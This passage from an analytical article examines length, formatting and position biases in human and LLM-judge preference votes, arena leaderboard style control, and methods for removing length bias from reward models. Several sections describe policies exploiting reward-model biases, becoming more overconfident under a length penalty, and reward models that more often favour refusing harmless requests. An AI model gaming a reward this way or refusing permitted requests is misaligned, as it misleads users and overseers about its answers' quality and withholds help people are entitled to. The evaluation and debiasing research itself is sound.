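LMArena controls its leaderboard and announced a change to its policies within days, whereas nobody controlled all the places where records competed. If companies could enter only the models they release, any drawbacks of their tuning would also affect their products, but they could still gain votes through length and formatting.

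## Controls applied before raters vote

Most controls in a good listening test also work when people or LLM judges compare two texts. The main exception is level matching, because giving two answers the same length means rewriting at least one of them.

| Audio control | Counterpart for text | What it removes | Main cost | Tested on text? | Does it transfer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
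| Hidden identity | Hide model names until after the vote | Reactions to a name | Almost none | Apparently not | Yes |
| Random order | Random sides for people, both orders for LLM judges | A constant advantage for one side | Twice the calls for a judge | On judges | Yes |
| Same playback equipment | Same display and formatting | Differences in appearance | Can remove useful structure | On judges, barely on people | Partly |
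| Clips ready to play together | Reveal both answers at once | Most differences in waiting time | Votes no longer reflect speed | Apparently not | Yes |
| Tie option | Tie option, ideally with "both bad" | Forced guesses | Fewer decisions | On judges, with mixed results | Yes, with care |
| Hidden reference and anchors | Pairs with a known better answer | Careless votes | Raters' time | Only as a screen | Yes, but length bias remains |
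| Instructions to listeners | Rules about length | Unknown | Little | No direct comparison | Partly |
| Level matching | Length budget | Most of the length difference | Changes the answers | On judges | Only for some tasks |

### Names and order

Readers may favour an answer because they know a famous company's model wrote it, just as listeners may favour an amplifier they know is expensive. Scale AI therefore reveals the models' names only after the user has voted. Nobody seems to have measured how much hiding the names changes votes on text, for example by showing the same answers with and without them.

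Raters can sometimes recognize a model even when its name is hidden. One of Scale AI's two responses comes from the model the user was already talking to, so the user may recognize its style. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons for training reward models. Its raters skip prompts about the assistant's identity, which excludes the most obvious clues to which model wrote a response.

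An answer's style can also reveal which model wrote it. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three experts compared a baseline model with versions trained to follow an Islamic ethical framework. The labels A and B were randomized for each pair, but the experts had helped develop the framework and the trained versions wrote much longer answers, so the experts could probably often guess which model wrote which answer.

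Randomizing the order works for text as it does for audio, but people and LLM judges need different procedures. An LLM judge keeps no memory between calls, so a developer can show it the same pair in both orders. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, avoided showing people both orders because they might remember the sentences or their earlier verdicts. It is safer to show each person a pair once and balance the orders across people.

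The order of responses seems to have little effect on trained human raters. In Wang and colleagues' data, ratings ran from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and averaged −0.003. Small leanings in opposite directions cancel out in that average. Code ratings favored the first response, averaging −0.128, more than six standard errors from zero, while general and multilingual ratings slightly favored the second. The code average is still small relative to the standard deviation of 1.9, and it may only mean that better models appeared first more often.

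LLM judges are less reliable. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, they favoured the first response in every language. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that judges picked the same position after the responses were swapped on 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

Showing pairs in both orders stops position from favouring one side, but it also pulls the result towards 50%. Suppose a judge chooses by position alone on 40% of pairs and prefers A on 80% of the others. Over both orders, A wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the time, which is less than the 80% it wins when position doesn't decide the vote.

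This shrinkage is misleading when it differs between comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position on 72% of the items with its own product descriptions, but on only 26% of those with other models' descriptions. It therefore seemed to favour its own texts less than other models' texts, by about 20 percentage points. Among items where it chose the same text in both orders, the gap was about 2 points in the opposite direction.

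Many developers record a tie when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Soumik tested this rule on five judges. On ordinary chatbot answers, agreement with human votes rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, though the gain was statistically significant for only one judge. On a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, agreement fell for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because the rule turned some correct verdicts into ties.

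### Formatting and waiting time

Listening tests play both clips through the same equipment. The nearest equivalent for text is to display both answers in the same font and column width, and to handle Markdown (the symbols that mark headings, lists and bold text) the same way in both. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes such a display, with two reports side by side, labelled "Report 1" and "Report 2".

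Answers shown in the same display can still differ in how well they are formatted. Scale AI showed each model's output unchanged, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned text without Markdown. Both models ranked low, but o3 rose from ninth place to fifth when Scale AI adjusted the scores for Markdown.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* showed raters the raw Markdown symbols instead of rendered formatting and told them to ignore the symbols. Bold text then doesn't stand out visually, but the many asterisks in a heavily formatted answer could put it at a disadvantage.

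Soumik tested formatting on its own, using pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, four of the five LLM judges chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time. Two people chose it 57% of the time, which is compatible with no preference given only 60 human votes.

Soumik recommends making the formatting uniform before judging. This is good advice for LLM judges, and removing bold text from both answers does little harm, but removing a table may make an answer worse. A table of prices is easier to use than a paragraph of them, and Wang and colleagues ask raters to prefer answers whose paragraphs, lists or tables make them more readable.

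Waiting time is easier to equalise. Compar:IA, the French arena, shows both answers together once they are ready. For video, *WorldJen* (2026) keeps the vote buttons inactive until both clips have loaded and are playing. Scale AI starts both responses together but shows them as the models write them, so a user can see which model is slower.

Equalising the wait for both answers is better than guessing its effect, because it is unclear which answer a wait favours. *compar:IA* (2026) suggests that faster answers may seem more fluent or reliable, but Scale AI's users tended to prefer the slower one. Generation time may still affect users' attention, as *compar:IA* also warns, but a long wait can hardly favour one answer if both appear together. Users do care about speed, which developers can measure separately.

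### Ties

A rater who has to choose but sees no difference in quality may choose based on length. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators called a pair a tie but the LLM judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. Some of those choices may reflect real differences that the annotators missed.

Forced choice is still common. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* allows no ties and relies on a majority of at least three annotators to settle ambiguous cases. This works if the annotators' guesses are random. But if each of three annotators has a 60% chance of picking the longer of two equally good reports, the majority will pick it 65% of the time, so voting makes the bias slightly worse.

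Raters differ widely in how often they choose a tie option. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found individual tie rates from 0% to 25.7%, and raters who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Alternatively, raters who guess may tend to guess alike, which would make them look more reliable than those who admit they can't tell.

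Separating good ties from bad ones also helps, as Scale AI does with "both good" and "both bad". When the experts in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* compared two of the trained versions, one expert called 50% of the pairs ties and said that both answers failed in another 29%. A single tie option would have merged these two groups.

Ties are also useful for training. If raters tie a 100-word answer with a 300-word one, their vote is evidence that the extra 200 words added nothing overall. Wang and colleagues leave out pairs whose average rating rounds to zero when they train reward models, but a developer can keep such pairs by giving each answer a target win probability of 50%, as Scale AI does in its rankings. This trains the reward model to give both answers similar scores.

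### Known-answer trials

Hidden references and anchors show whether a listener is paying attention. The equivalent check for text is a pair in which one answer is obviously worse, for instance because it is about the wrong topic. ABX tests have no useful counterpart for text, since readers can nearly always see that two answers differ. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) dropped 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs and other irregularities.

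Known-answer trials can't detect length bias if the better answer is always the longer one, because a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass them all. The shorter answer should be the better one in some trials.

Having raters judge the same pairs twice shows how noisy their votes are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten of the participants judged some pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better". These votes are more reliable, but they exclude the close cases in which presentation probably matters most.

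Screening raters by how well they agree with each other is riskier. Wang and colleagues collect three to five ratings per pair and keep the three that agree most. If three raters slightly prefer the longer answer and two prefer the shorter one, this can turn a 3–2 split into a unanimous vote for the longer answer. The ITU's guides to listening tests rule out dropping listeners because their ratings are far from the average, and the same objection applies here.

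### What raters learn about length

Published guidelines from 2025 and 2026 mostly treat length as a minor matter, but they differ on when it should count.

Wang and colleagues tell raters that verbosity should usually not directly affect the ranking. Irrelevant detail counts against clarity, and missing information counts against completeness. If two responses are otherwise tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one. This tie-breaker deliberately introduces a small bias towards brevity, which may offset some of the usual bias towards longer responses.

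Apple's internal guidelines from January 2025 leaked to the trade press. According to Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines*, raters judge whether a response is too long, too short or about right for the request, and a long response can still get the top mark for concision. The rating software rejects the highest satisfaction rating for a response that the rater has marked as overly verbose.

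Annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) put correctness first and consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* sets no weights for different qualities in order to learn how people trade them off. That aim is reasonable, but any length bias stays in the data.

No published experiment seems to compare votes collected with and without instructions to ignore presentation, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. The experts in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* were told to judge content rather than presentation and not to let minor differences in style decide, but their preferences were still associated with response length. Some of that association may be legitimate, because they also had to reward completeness.

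In Wang and colleagues' study, 31% of the raters' short explanations contained a word about length or detail. The list of words includes "thorough" and "comprehensive" as well as "long", so the result shows how hard it is to separate length from the qualities raters are supposed to reward, not that the raters ignored their instructions.

### A length budget for news summaries

A length budget is the closest equivalent of level matching for text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. Four language models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four LLM judges, with no human raters, compared the summaries in pairs.

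Each summary had a target of a tenth of the article's length. Simply asking for that length didn't work well. The best model's first draft was within 10% of the target for 60% of the articles, and the worst model's for only 7%. Zarei and colleagues therefore used a loop:

1. The model writes a summary.
2. A program counts the words and accepts the summary if it is within 10% of the target.
3. If not, the program gives the model its word count, the target and the difference, and the model revises.
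4. After five failed attempts, the model starts a new conversation with a stated limit of 80% of the target, and 60% in any later restart. The program still checks against the real target.
5. After 100 attempts, the program keeps the closest draft.

Only four of the 800 summaries reached the last step, and all four were within 17% of their targets. The models averaged between 1.4 and 5.1 attempts. The feedback contains only numbers, so it can't direct the model to particular facts, but the model still selects what to add or cut.

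The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons before the loop and 57% after it. Not all of this drop is a reduction in bias. The first drafts were mostly too short, and one model's median draft was only 23% of the target length. A summary that short probably leaves out important facts, so a judge would be right to prefer a longer one. The loop gave that model room to include those facts.

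### Why 57% remained

Zarei and colleagues report that the mean gap between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one. A one-word difference seems too small to produce a 57% win rate, and the pairs were probably not matched that closely. The figure appears to be the winner's length minus the loser's, so pairs won by the shorter summary count as negative and partly offset the rest. If every pair differed by 7 words and the longer summary won 57% of the time, the mean would be 0.57 × 7 − 0.43 × 7, or about one word.

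The rules also allow larger gaps. For a 1,000-word article, summaries of 90 and 110 words both pass, though the second is 22% longer. The same ratio in sound amplitude would be 1.7 dB, which is about the smallest change that listeners notice in music and far more than engineers accept when they match levels.

All four judges chose the longer summary more than half the time, with shares from 54.7% to 59.1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The judges may have been biased towards length, but a few extra words can also hold another fact, and better summarisers may use more of the length they are allowed. A tighter length band would help separate these explanations. If the longer summary still won 57% of the time when no pair differed by more than two words, length itself could hardly be the reason.

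### Order effects after length control

With the lengths controlled and no tie option, the verdict changed when the summaries were swapped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict on half the pairs, but DeepSeek V3.1, which had the highest rate, favored the first summary shown. When the article came before the summaries, it picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second in both on only 1%.

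In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to prefer the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't tell which summary is better. This is plausible, but they measured the effect of position only on the length-controlled summaries, so the study doesn't show how much the length budget increased it.

They then tried two remedies, a tie option and reflection. In reflection, the judge first analyses each summary separately against four criteria, such as consistency with the article, and then compares the two on each criterion. This table shows how often the verdict changed with the order of the summaries when the article came first. A tie in only one of the two orders counts as a change.

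| Judge | Forced choice | Tie option only | Tie option and reflection | Same winner in both orders, with tie option and reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 37.7% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 39.2% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25.2% | 38.6% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 53.2% | 69.8% | 18.1% | 23.2% |

Adding only a tie option made the judges less consistent. DeepSeek's inconsistency rate rose by more than 16 points even though it called a tie in only one of 1,200 pairs, so mentioning ties in the prompt changed its other choices.

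Together, the remedies reduced order disagreement by 44% to 65% relative to judging each criterion separately with neither remedy. That baseline was often less consistent than a single overall verdict. Compared with the ordinary forced choice in the table, the combination did better for three judges and worse for GPT-4o-mini. This comparison is rough because the last two columns pool verdicts on four criteria.

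The judges also became more consistent largely by calling ties. With both remedies, they called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "equal" would never change its verdict with the order. The results are useful to a developer who wants to discard unreliable verdicts, but they don't show that the remaining verdicts are closer to what people prefer.

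### What a length budget measures

Unlike level matching, a length budget changes what the votes measure. Raters now judge which model writes better at a given length, which is the right comparison for a news app with room for 80 words but often not for a chatbot.

A word budget can hide differences in how well models choose the length of an answer. Suppose someone asks which time zone Lima is in, and one model answers in a sentence while another writes 200 words on the history of Peruvian timekeeping. Under a 100-word budget, the first model has to pad its answer and the second has to cut. Raters might then find the two answers equally good, and the first model would no longer gain votes for keeping its answer suitably short. Matching answers within ranges of length, as AdapAlpaca does, has the same drawback.

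If a length budget makes both answers in every training pair the same length, the votes contain no information about how a reward model's score should change with length. The score will still depend on length in some way, and a policy trained against it can exploit that. A developer who trains on length-matched pairs should also limit the length of the policy's answers, or include some pairs in which the models chose their own lengths.

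### Randomised length and single-property pairs

Another option is to randomize length. For each prompt, a separate coin flip for each model decides whether it should write about 150 or about 300 words, so neither model's responses are longer on average.

In the invented example from the first section, A is worse than B by 0.2. If an answer of twice the length gains 0.4, A wins 55% of the comparisons in which it is longer, 45% of those with equal lengths and 35% of those in which it is shorter. Overall, it wins 45%, so B correctly ranks higher. Comparing the three groups also shows how much the extra length sways voters, which can't be measured with a fixed budget.

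No published preference dataset seems to use this design. It would need something like Zarei and colleagues' loop, because models often miss a requested length. Other drawbacks are that the models don't choose their own lengths and that the estimate would still combine the value of extra content with any bias towards length.

To isolate the bias, an experimenter needs pairs that differ in only one property. Soumik's answers in Markdown and plain prose are one example, and the padded answers described earlier do the same for length. Such pairs measure how strongly raters respond to the property, but they don't show which of two models is better.

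A developer could combine these methods by collecting most votes on answers of natural length, randomising the length in a smaller sample, and adding a few hundred padded pairs to check the raters. The ordinary votes would still show whether a model chooses suitable lengths, and the other two sets would show how much to trust those votes.

### Preference data for generated audio

All the audio controls, including level matching, apply unchanged to a reward model that scores music or other sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues also recommend balancing the order of the systems across listeners, having several listeners judge each item, and accounting in the analysis for repeated ratings by the same person.

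A reward model trained on the original files can learn to favour loud clips even if listeners heard every clip at equal loudness. Suppose one generator is both better and louder than another. Listeners who hear the two at equal loudness prefer the first for its quality, but in the original files the preferred clips are also louder. The developer should apply the same gain to the training files as to the listeners' clips, and normalise the loudness of the policy's output before scoring it.

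Duration, like text length, is harder to control because changing it can also change other qualities that raters judge. Cutting a three-minute song to 30 seconds makes it comparable with a short clip, but listeners can no longer judge whether the whole song holds together. With generated speech, a developer can match the loudness of two answers exactly, but if one has more content, matching their durations means changing the words or the speaking rate.

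## Corrections applied after the votes

After people have voted, an analyst can estimate how much length and formatting affected the votes and subtract that effect from the models' scores. A developer can try to remove the same influence from a reward model. Both corrections depend on an estimate that may include some of the effect of real quality. Audio engineers avoid this problem by matching loudness before listeners compare recordings, so they don't need to know how strongly listeners favour louder sound.

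### Reading scores at equal style

LMSYS introduced style control on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in August 2024. It adds the γz terms from the first section to the Bradley-Terry model. Each vote is a row of data, with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model. Four more columns hold the differences in length, headers, bold passages and lists. A logistic regression then finds the model scores and style coefficients that together best predict the votes.

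For answers of LA and LB tokens, the length column holds the standardised relative difference described earlier, (LA − LB) / (LA + LB). The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval uses tanh((LA − LB)/s) instead, where s is the standard deviation of the raw differences. If s is 400 tokens, a gap of 400 gives 0.76 and a gap of 800 gives 0.96, so further tokens add little. Neither the tanh term nor the relative difference can exceed 1, however long one answer is.

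The analyst sets every z to zero to compare the models' scores at equal style. Suppose model A wins 58% of its comparisons with model B, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. A's lead in log-odds is 0.32. Subtracting the Chatbot Arena length coefficient of 0.249 leaves 0.07, which gives an expected win rate of 52%. On the Elo scale used in chess, length accounts for 43 points of A's 56-point lead.

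Votes between A and B can't determine the length coefficient, because the difference in length between their answers never changes. The coefficient has to come from votes on other models, so style control assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect whichever models wrote the answers.

### The rank changes of August 2024

This table shows how the overall ranks of six models changed with each set of controls.

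| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. The post also says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts.

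Five models shared 6th place before the correction, so a modest drop in score could move one of them past several others.

Controlling for formatting alone moved the 20 listed models by an average of 3.4 places, compared with 2.0 for length alone and 2.9 for both. This is surprising, since length has by far the largest coefficient. It is probably partly because the formatting coefficients absorb some of the effect of length when length is left out. Models may also differ more consistently in how they format answers than in how much they write.

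LMSYS presented the analysis as an answer to users who had asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked so low when anecdotal experience suggested it should rank higher. The new ranks fit those impressions, but this is weak evidence that the new ranks are more accurate, because the post doesn't compare them with an independent measure of quality.

### When better answers are longer

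When the regression mistakes the value of extra content for an effect of length, as in the earlier example of a model that writes more on its strongest subjects, the mistake also spreads to other models. Suppose that voters don't care about length at all, and that three models each face model B:

- A writes as much as B on half of the prompts and wins 55% of those comparisons. On the other half it adds a worked solution, which makes its answer one standard deviation longer, and it wins 65%.
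- C always adds one standard deviation of padding. Voters ignore the padding, and C wins 50%.
- D always writes one standard deviation less than B, leaves out nothing that voters want, and also wins 50%.

A wins more often when its responses are longer, so the regression gives length a coefficient of 0.4 and fits all the results perfectly.

| Model | Win rate against B | Estimated win rate at equal style |
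| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 40% |
| D | 50% | 60% |

The correction ranks D first, although A writes the best answers and won the most votes. It lowers C's score to remove a bonus C never received and raises D's score to offset a penalty D never suffered.

LMSYS planned to measure the effects of length and formatting with randomised trials, which could separate those effects from that of real quality. No such trial appears in Arena's changelog, which covers July 2025 to October 2026.

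### Arena's later corrections

In August 2025, Arena decided to temporarily rank search models without style control, and no later changelog entry up to 26 October 2026 reverses that decision. The search scores therefore apparently still include the effects of length and formatting. The announcement implies that style control was then the default on other leaderboards, but the changelog doesn't state the current default for ordinary text.

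In May 2026, Arena added two other terms to the regression so that it could count votes from ordinary chats, 10% of which it had been turning into comparisons since March. The terms correct the position and company biases it had found in those votes. One gives the left-hand answer a constant advantage in these comparisons, and the other marks a model from the same company as the earlier one. The regression estimates both effects and removes them from the model scores. The terms apply to the text, image-understanding, search and document leaderboards, so the search ranking now has corrections for position and company but, by default, none for style.

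The position term is safer than style control, because being on the left can't make an answer better. The company term is harder to judge, because people choose which model to chat with and may already like that company's models. Counting this preference as quality would favour companies that are already popular. But a model similar to the one they chose may also continue the conversation more smoothly, which helps the user.

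Arena removes some votes entirely. In July 2025 it strengthened a filter for conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to. The change affected less than 4% of votes and corrects for some of the cases in which hiding the models' names failed. In September 2025 Arena also began to drop votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, to remove arbitrary votes. The changelog doesn't define an anomalous pattern. If disagreeing with the majority counts as anomalous, the filter has the same drawback as screening raters by agreement.

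### Removing length from a reward

Correcting a leaderboard doesn't correct a reward model trained on the same votes. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 works that try to reduce biases in reward models or in preference training, and the results in this part are taken from it.

Several methods estimate how much of the reward comes from length and remove that part. ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, called heads. Training pushes one head to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other. The method brought the correlation between length and reward close to zero on new preference data and largely preserved accuracy. At equal response lengths, the resulting policies scored higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model.

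Other researchers have not reproduced ODIN's advantage. In a test by Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), an ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%. They compared the two after the same amount of training, when the ODIN policy's answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261), so their test differed somewhat from the one in which ODIN had done better. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) reported a much worse result for ODIN, but their ODIN policy also did worse than the model they started from, which suggests that the training itself may have failed.

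*Post-hoc reward calibration* (2025) needs no retraining. It fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts the curve from the scores. This raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.93 percentage points across 33 reward models. In policy training, it raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points. The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length, so when longer answers are better, it also removes the reward for that difference in quality.

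*Bias fitting to mitigate length bias of reward model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, ACL 2026) also fits a curve, but uses it to train a reward model whose scores are uncorrelated with that curve. A curve fits better than a straight line because the reward from an uncorrected model tends to level off after roughly 100 tokens. In all seven settings tested, length-controlled win rates rose and answers got shorter. The reward model's accuracy changed by less than one point.

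### Changing what the reward model learns from

Kim, Oh and Lee's method, presented at AAAI in 2026, adds counterfactual pairs to the training data. Some pairs have similar content but different lengths, and others have similar lengths but different content. The reward model can then learn the separate effects of length and content, as in the experiments with single-property pairs described earlier. In policy training, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19% to 37%. However, their accuracy test for the reward model included only pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so a model that always favoured the shorter answer would get a perfect score.

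The response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model of Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keeps the response fixed and changes the prompt. One version of the prompt adds a length requirement, and the reward model learns to score the response by whether it meets that requirement. This teaches the model to distinguish a long response from one that is longer than the user wanted. The policy trained with this method did better than its baseline. The researchers also tested the reward model for formatting bias, but did not test the policy's answers for it.

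Bu and colleagues also let the right length depend on the prompt. Like ODIN, their reward model has two heads, but it keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. Length can then count for more when a user asks for a detailed plan than when they ask for a date. Their policy won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected one and lost 28%, and its answers were about 13% shorter. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the result comes from a single training run.

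They developed this method because uniform corrections lost accuracy, as the first section described. One such correction, balancing the training data by length as Singhal and colleagues had done, lowered the reward model's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. The resulting policy won only 25% of comparisons with the ordinary one and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before this training. Balancing seems to have overcorrected, removing useful content along with the bias.

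The prompt-dependent approach fits the evidence about length best, since it doesn't assume extra words are always worthless. But it has to learn the right length for each prompt from the same biased votes. If raters favour padding in answers to medical questions, the reward model can learn that medical questions call for long answers.

### What can happen after a correction

Reducing a reward model's reliance on length can push the policy towards another of the model's biases during training, which is called reward bias substitution. For example, if a reward model favours both length and a confident tone, the policy may gain more by sounding confident once length no longer raises the reward.

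*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The classification depends on whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improved | Success | Contaminated success |
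| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can have two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would help, or length may carry real information in that setting, so that removing even a little of its influence makes the answers worse. The paper suggests testing a range of strengths. If none improves on the uncorrected policy, the second explanation is more likely.

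Substitution requires the unwanted features to be related, and some evidence suggests they are. Researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controls for model and prompt. A penalty on length could therefore make a policy more agreeable. But when the researchers used the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts, they found no reliable link with length, so the result depends on how one measures agreement.

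### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a penalty on length. The score for each response was

reward − λ × tokens/100

The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the leading reward models tested in the earlier section on training. The twelve training runs used penalties (λ) of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. Each run had 600 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied requests.

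They then tested the policies on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, each policy also had to output a probability that its answer was correct. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
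| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62%) | 61% (59–63%) | 62% (60–63%) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58%) | 52% (47–57%) | 41% (29–52%) |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82%) | 82% (80–83%) | 84% (82–85%) |
| Telling right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

The last row is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing.

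The larger penalty shortened answers, as intended, but the policy also got many more of the open-ended questions wrong and became slightly more confident. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't fall, so a developer who checked only that score and answer length would have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty caused none of this damage. The policies showed no significant change in how often they abandoned an answer when a user objected.

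The policy became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 points with λ = 8. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points come from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence.

This makes the harm more certain than the label "substitution". The researchers argue that reward models favour confident wording and that a length penalty removes hedges such as "I think". That is plausible, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise such phrases. But the experiment didn't measure hedging in the policy's ordinary answers, or whether the policy relied more on sounding confident than before. It also doesn't explain why a penalty on long answers would damage short answers to trivia questions. If the rise in confidence is a side effect of that damage, "overcorrection" might be the better description.

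The size of the penalty also matters. Training without a penalty lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little growth to correct. The smaller penalty returned the answers to about their original length, and the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. The larger penalty cut them to well below their original length. The researchers reasonably attribute the unclear result at λ = 4 to having only four seeds, but the experiment doesn't show that a modest correction does harm.

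The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

Other work gives some evidence that removing one bias can strengthen another. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three larger models with a similar penalty and found that answer quality still declined late in training. The remaining problem was excessive refusals, which the penalty didn't address. They showed this with examples but did not measure whether refusals were more common than in the policy trained without the penalty.

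George Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted training data to reduce style bias, which lowered a reward model's score on one set of safety questions by 44 percentage points. They traced the drop to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The reweighting gave those pairs less influence, so the reward model more often favoured refusing harmless requests.

### Correcting the wrong correlation

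A correction can also fail because it removes a correlation that training never uses. Suppose that, among answers to the same prompt, each extra 100 tokens raises the reward by 0.05. Across the pooled answers to all prompts, the slope is 0.15, because prompts that call for long answers also tend to get higher rewards. A developer who subtracts 0.15 per 100 tokens removes the overall correlation, but among answers to the same prompt, the reward now falls by 0.10 per 100 tokens. Policy training compares answers to the same prompt, so it will favour shorter ones.

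In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and five reward models each selected the answer they scored highest. Post-hoc reward calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation before | After | Win rate of calibrated choice |
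| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

The length-controlled win rates compare each reward model's choices after calibration with its choices before. Two of the five reward models made significantly worse choices after calibration, but only by a point or two. The correlation is also a poor predictor of how much a model's choices worsen. Skywork's smallest model ended up with the strongest preference for short answers, yet its choices improved the most.

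On school maths problems, calibration had the opposite effect, leaving all five reward models favouring longer answers to the same problem. This may be because harder problems get longer solutions and lower rewards, so the fitted curve slopes down and subtracting it favours longer answers. The accuracy of the chosen solutions fell by 3.6 percentage points for the Allen Institute's model and changed by at most 0.6 points for the others.

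The researchers also tested a method by Fein and colleagues, which finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that corresponds to length and removes it. The method improved the choices of four of the five reward models and worsened those of the Allen Institute's. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, and they tested calibration at a single strength, as in the original implementation, without tuning it for each reward model. An outside comparison of the two methods would be more convincing.

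### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Researchers usually test reward models on a fixed set of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score from such a test can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Four projects can use the same reward model and the same correction, get identical test scores, and still end up with four different results because each starts from a different language model.

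The proof uses a simple invented case. The original reward is length plus confidence plus quality, and the correction removes length. In the test set, the three features are unrelated. In the answers of the language model that the developer is about to train, they may be correlated. Removing length from the reward then changes the average of each other feature by minus its correlation with length, divided by β. (All features here have a standard deviation of 1.) This is the covariance rule from the earlier section on training, applied to the part of the reward that the correction removed. With β = 1, the outcomes can look like this:

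| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
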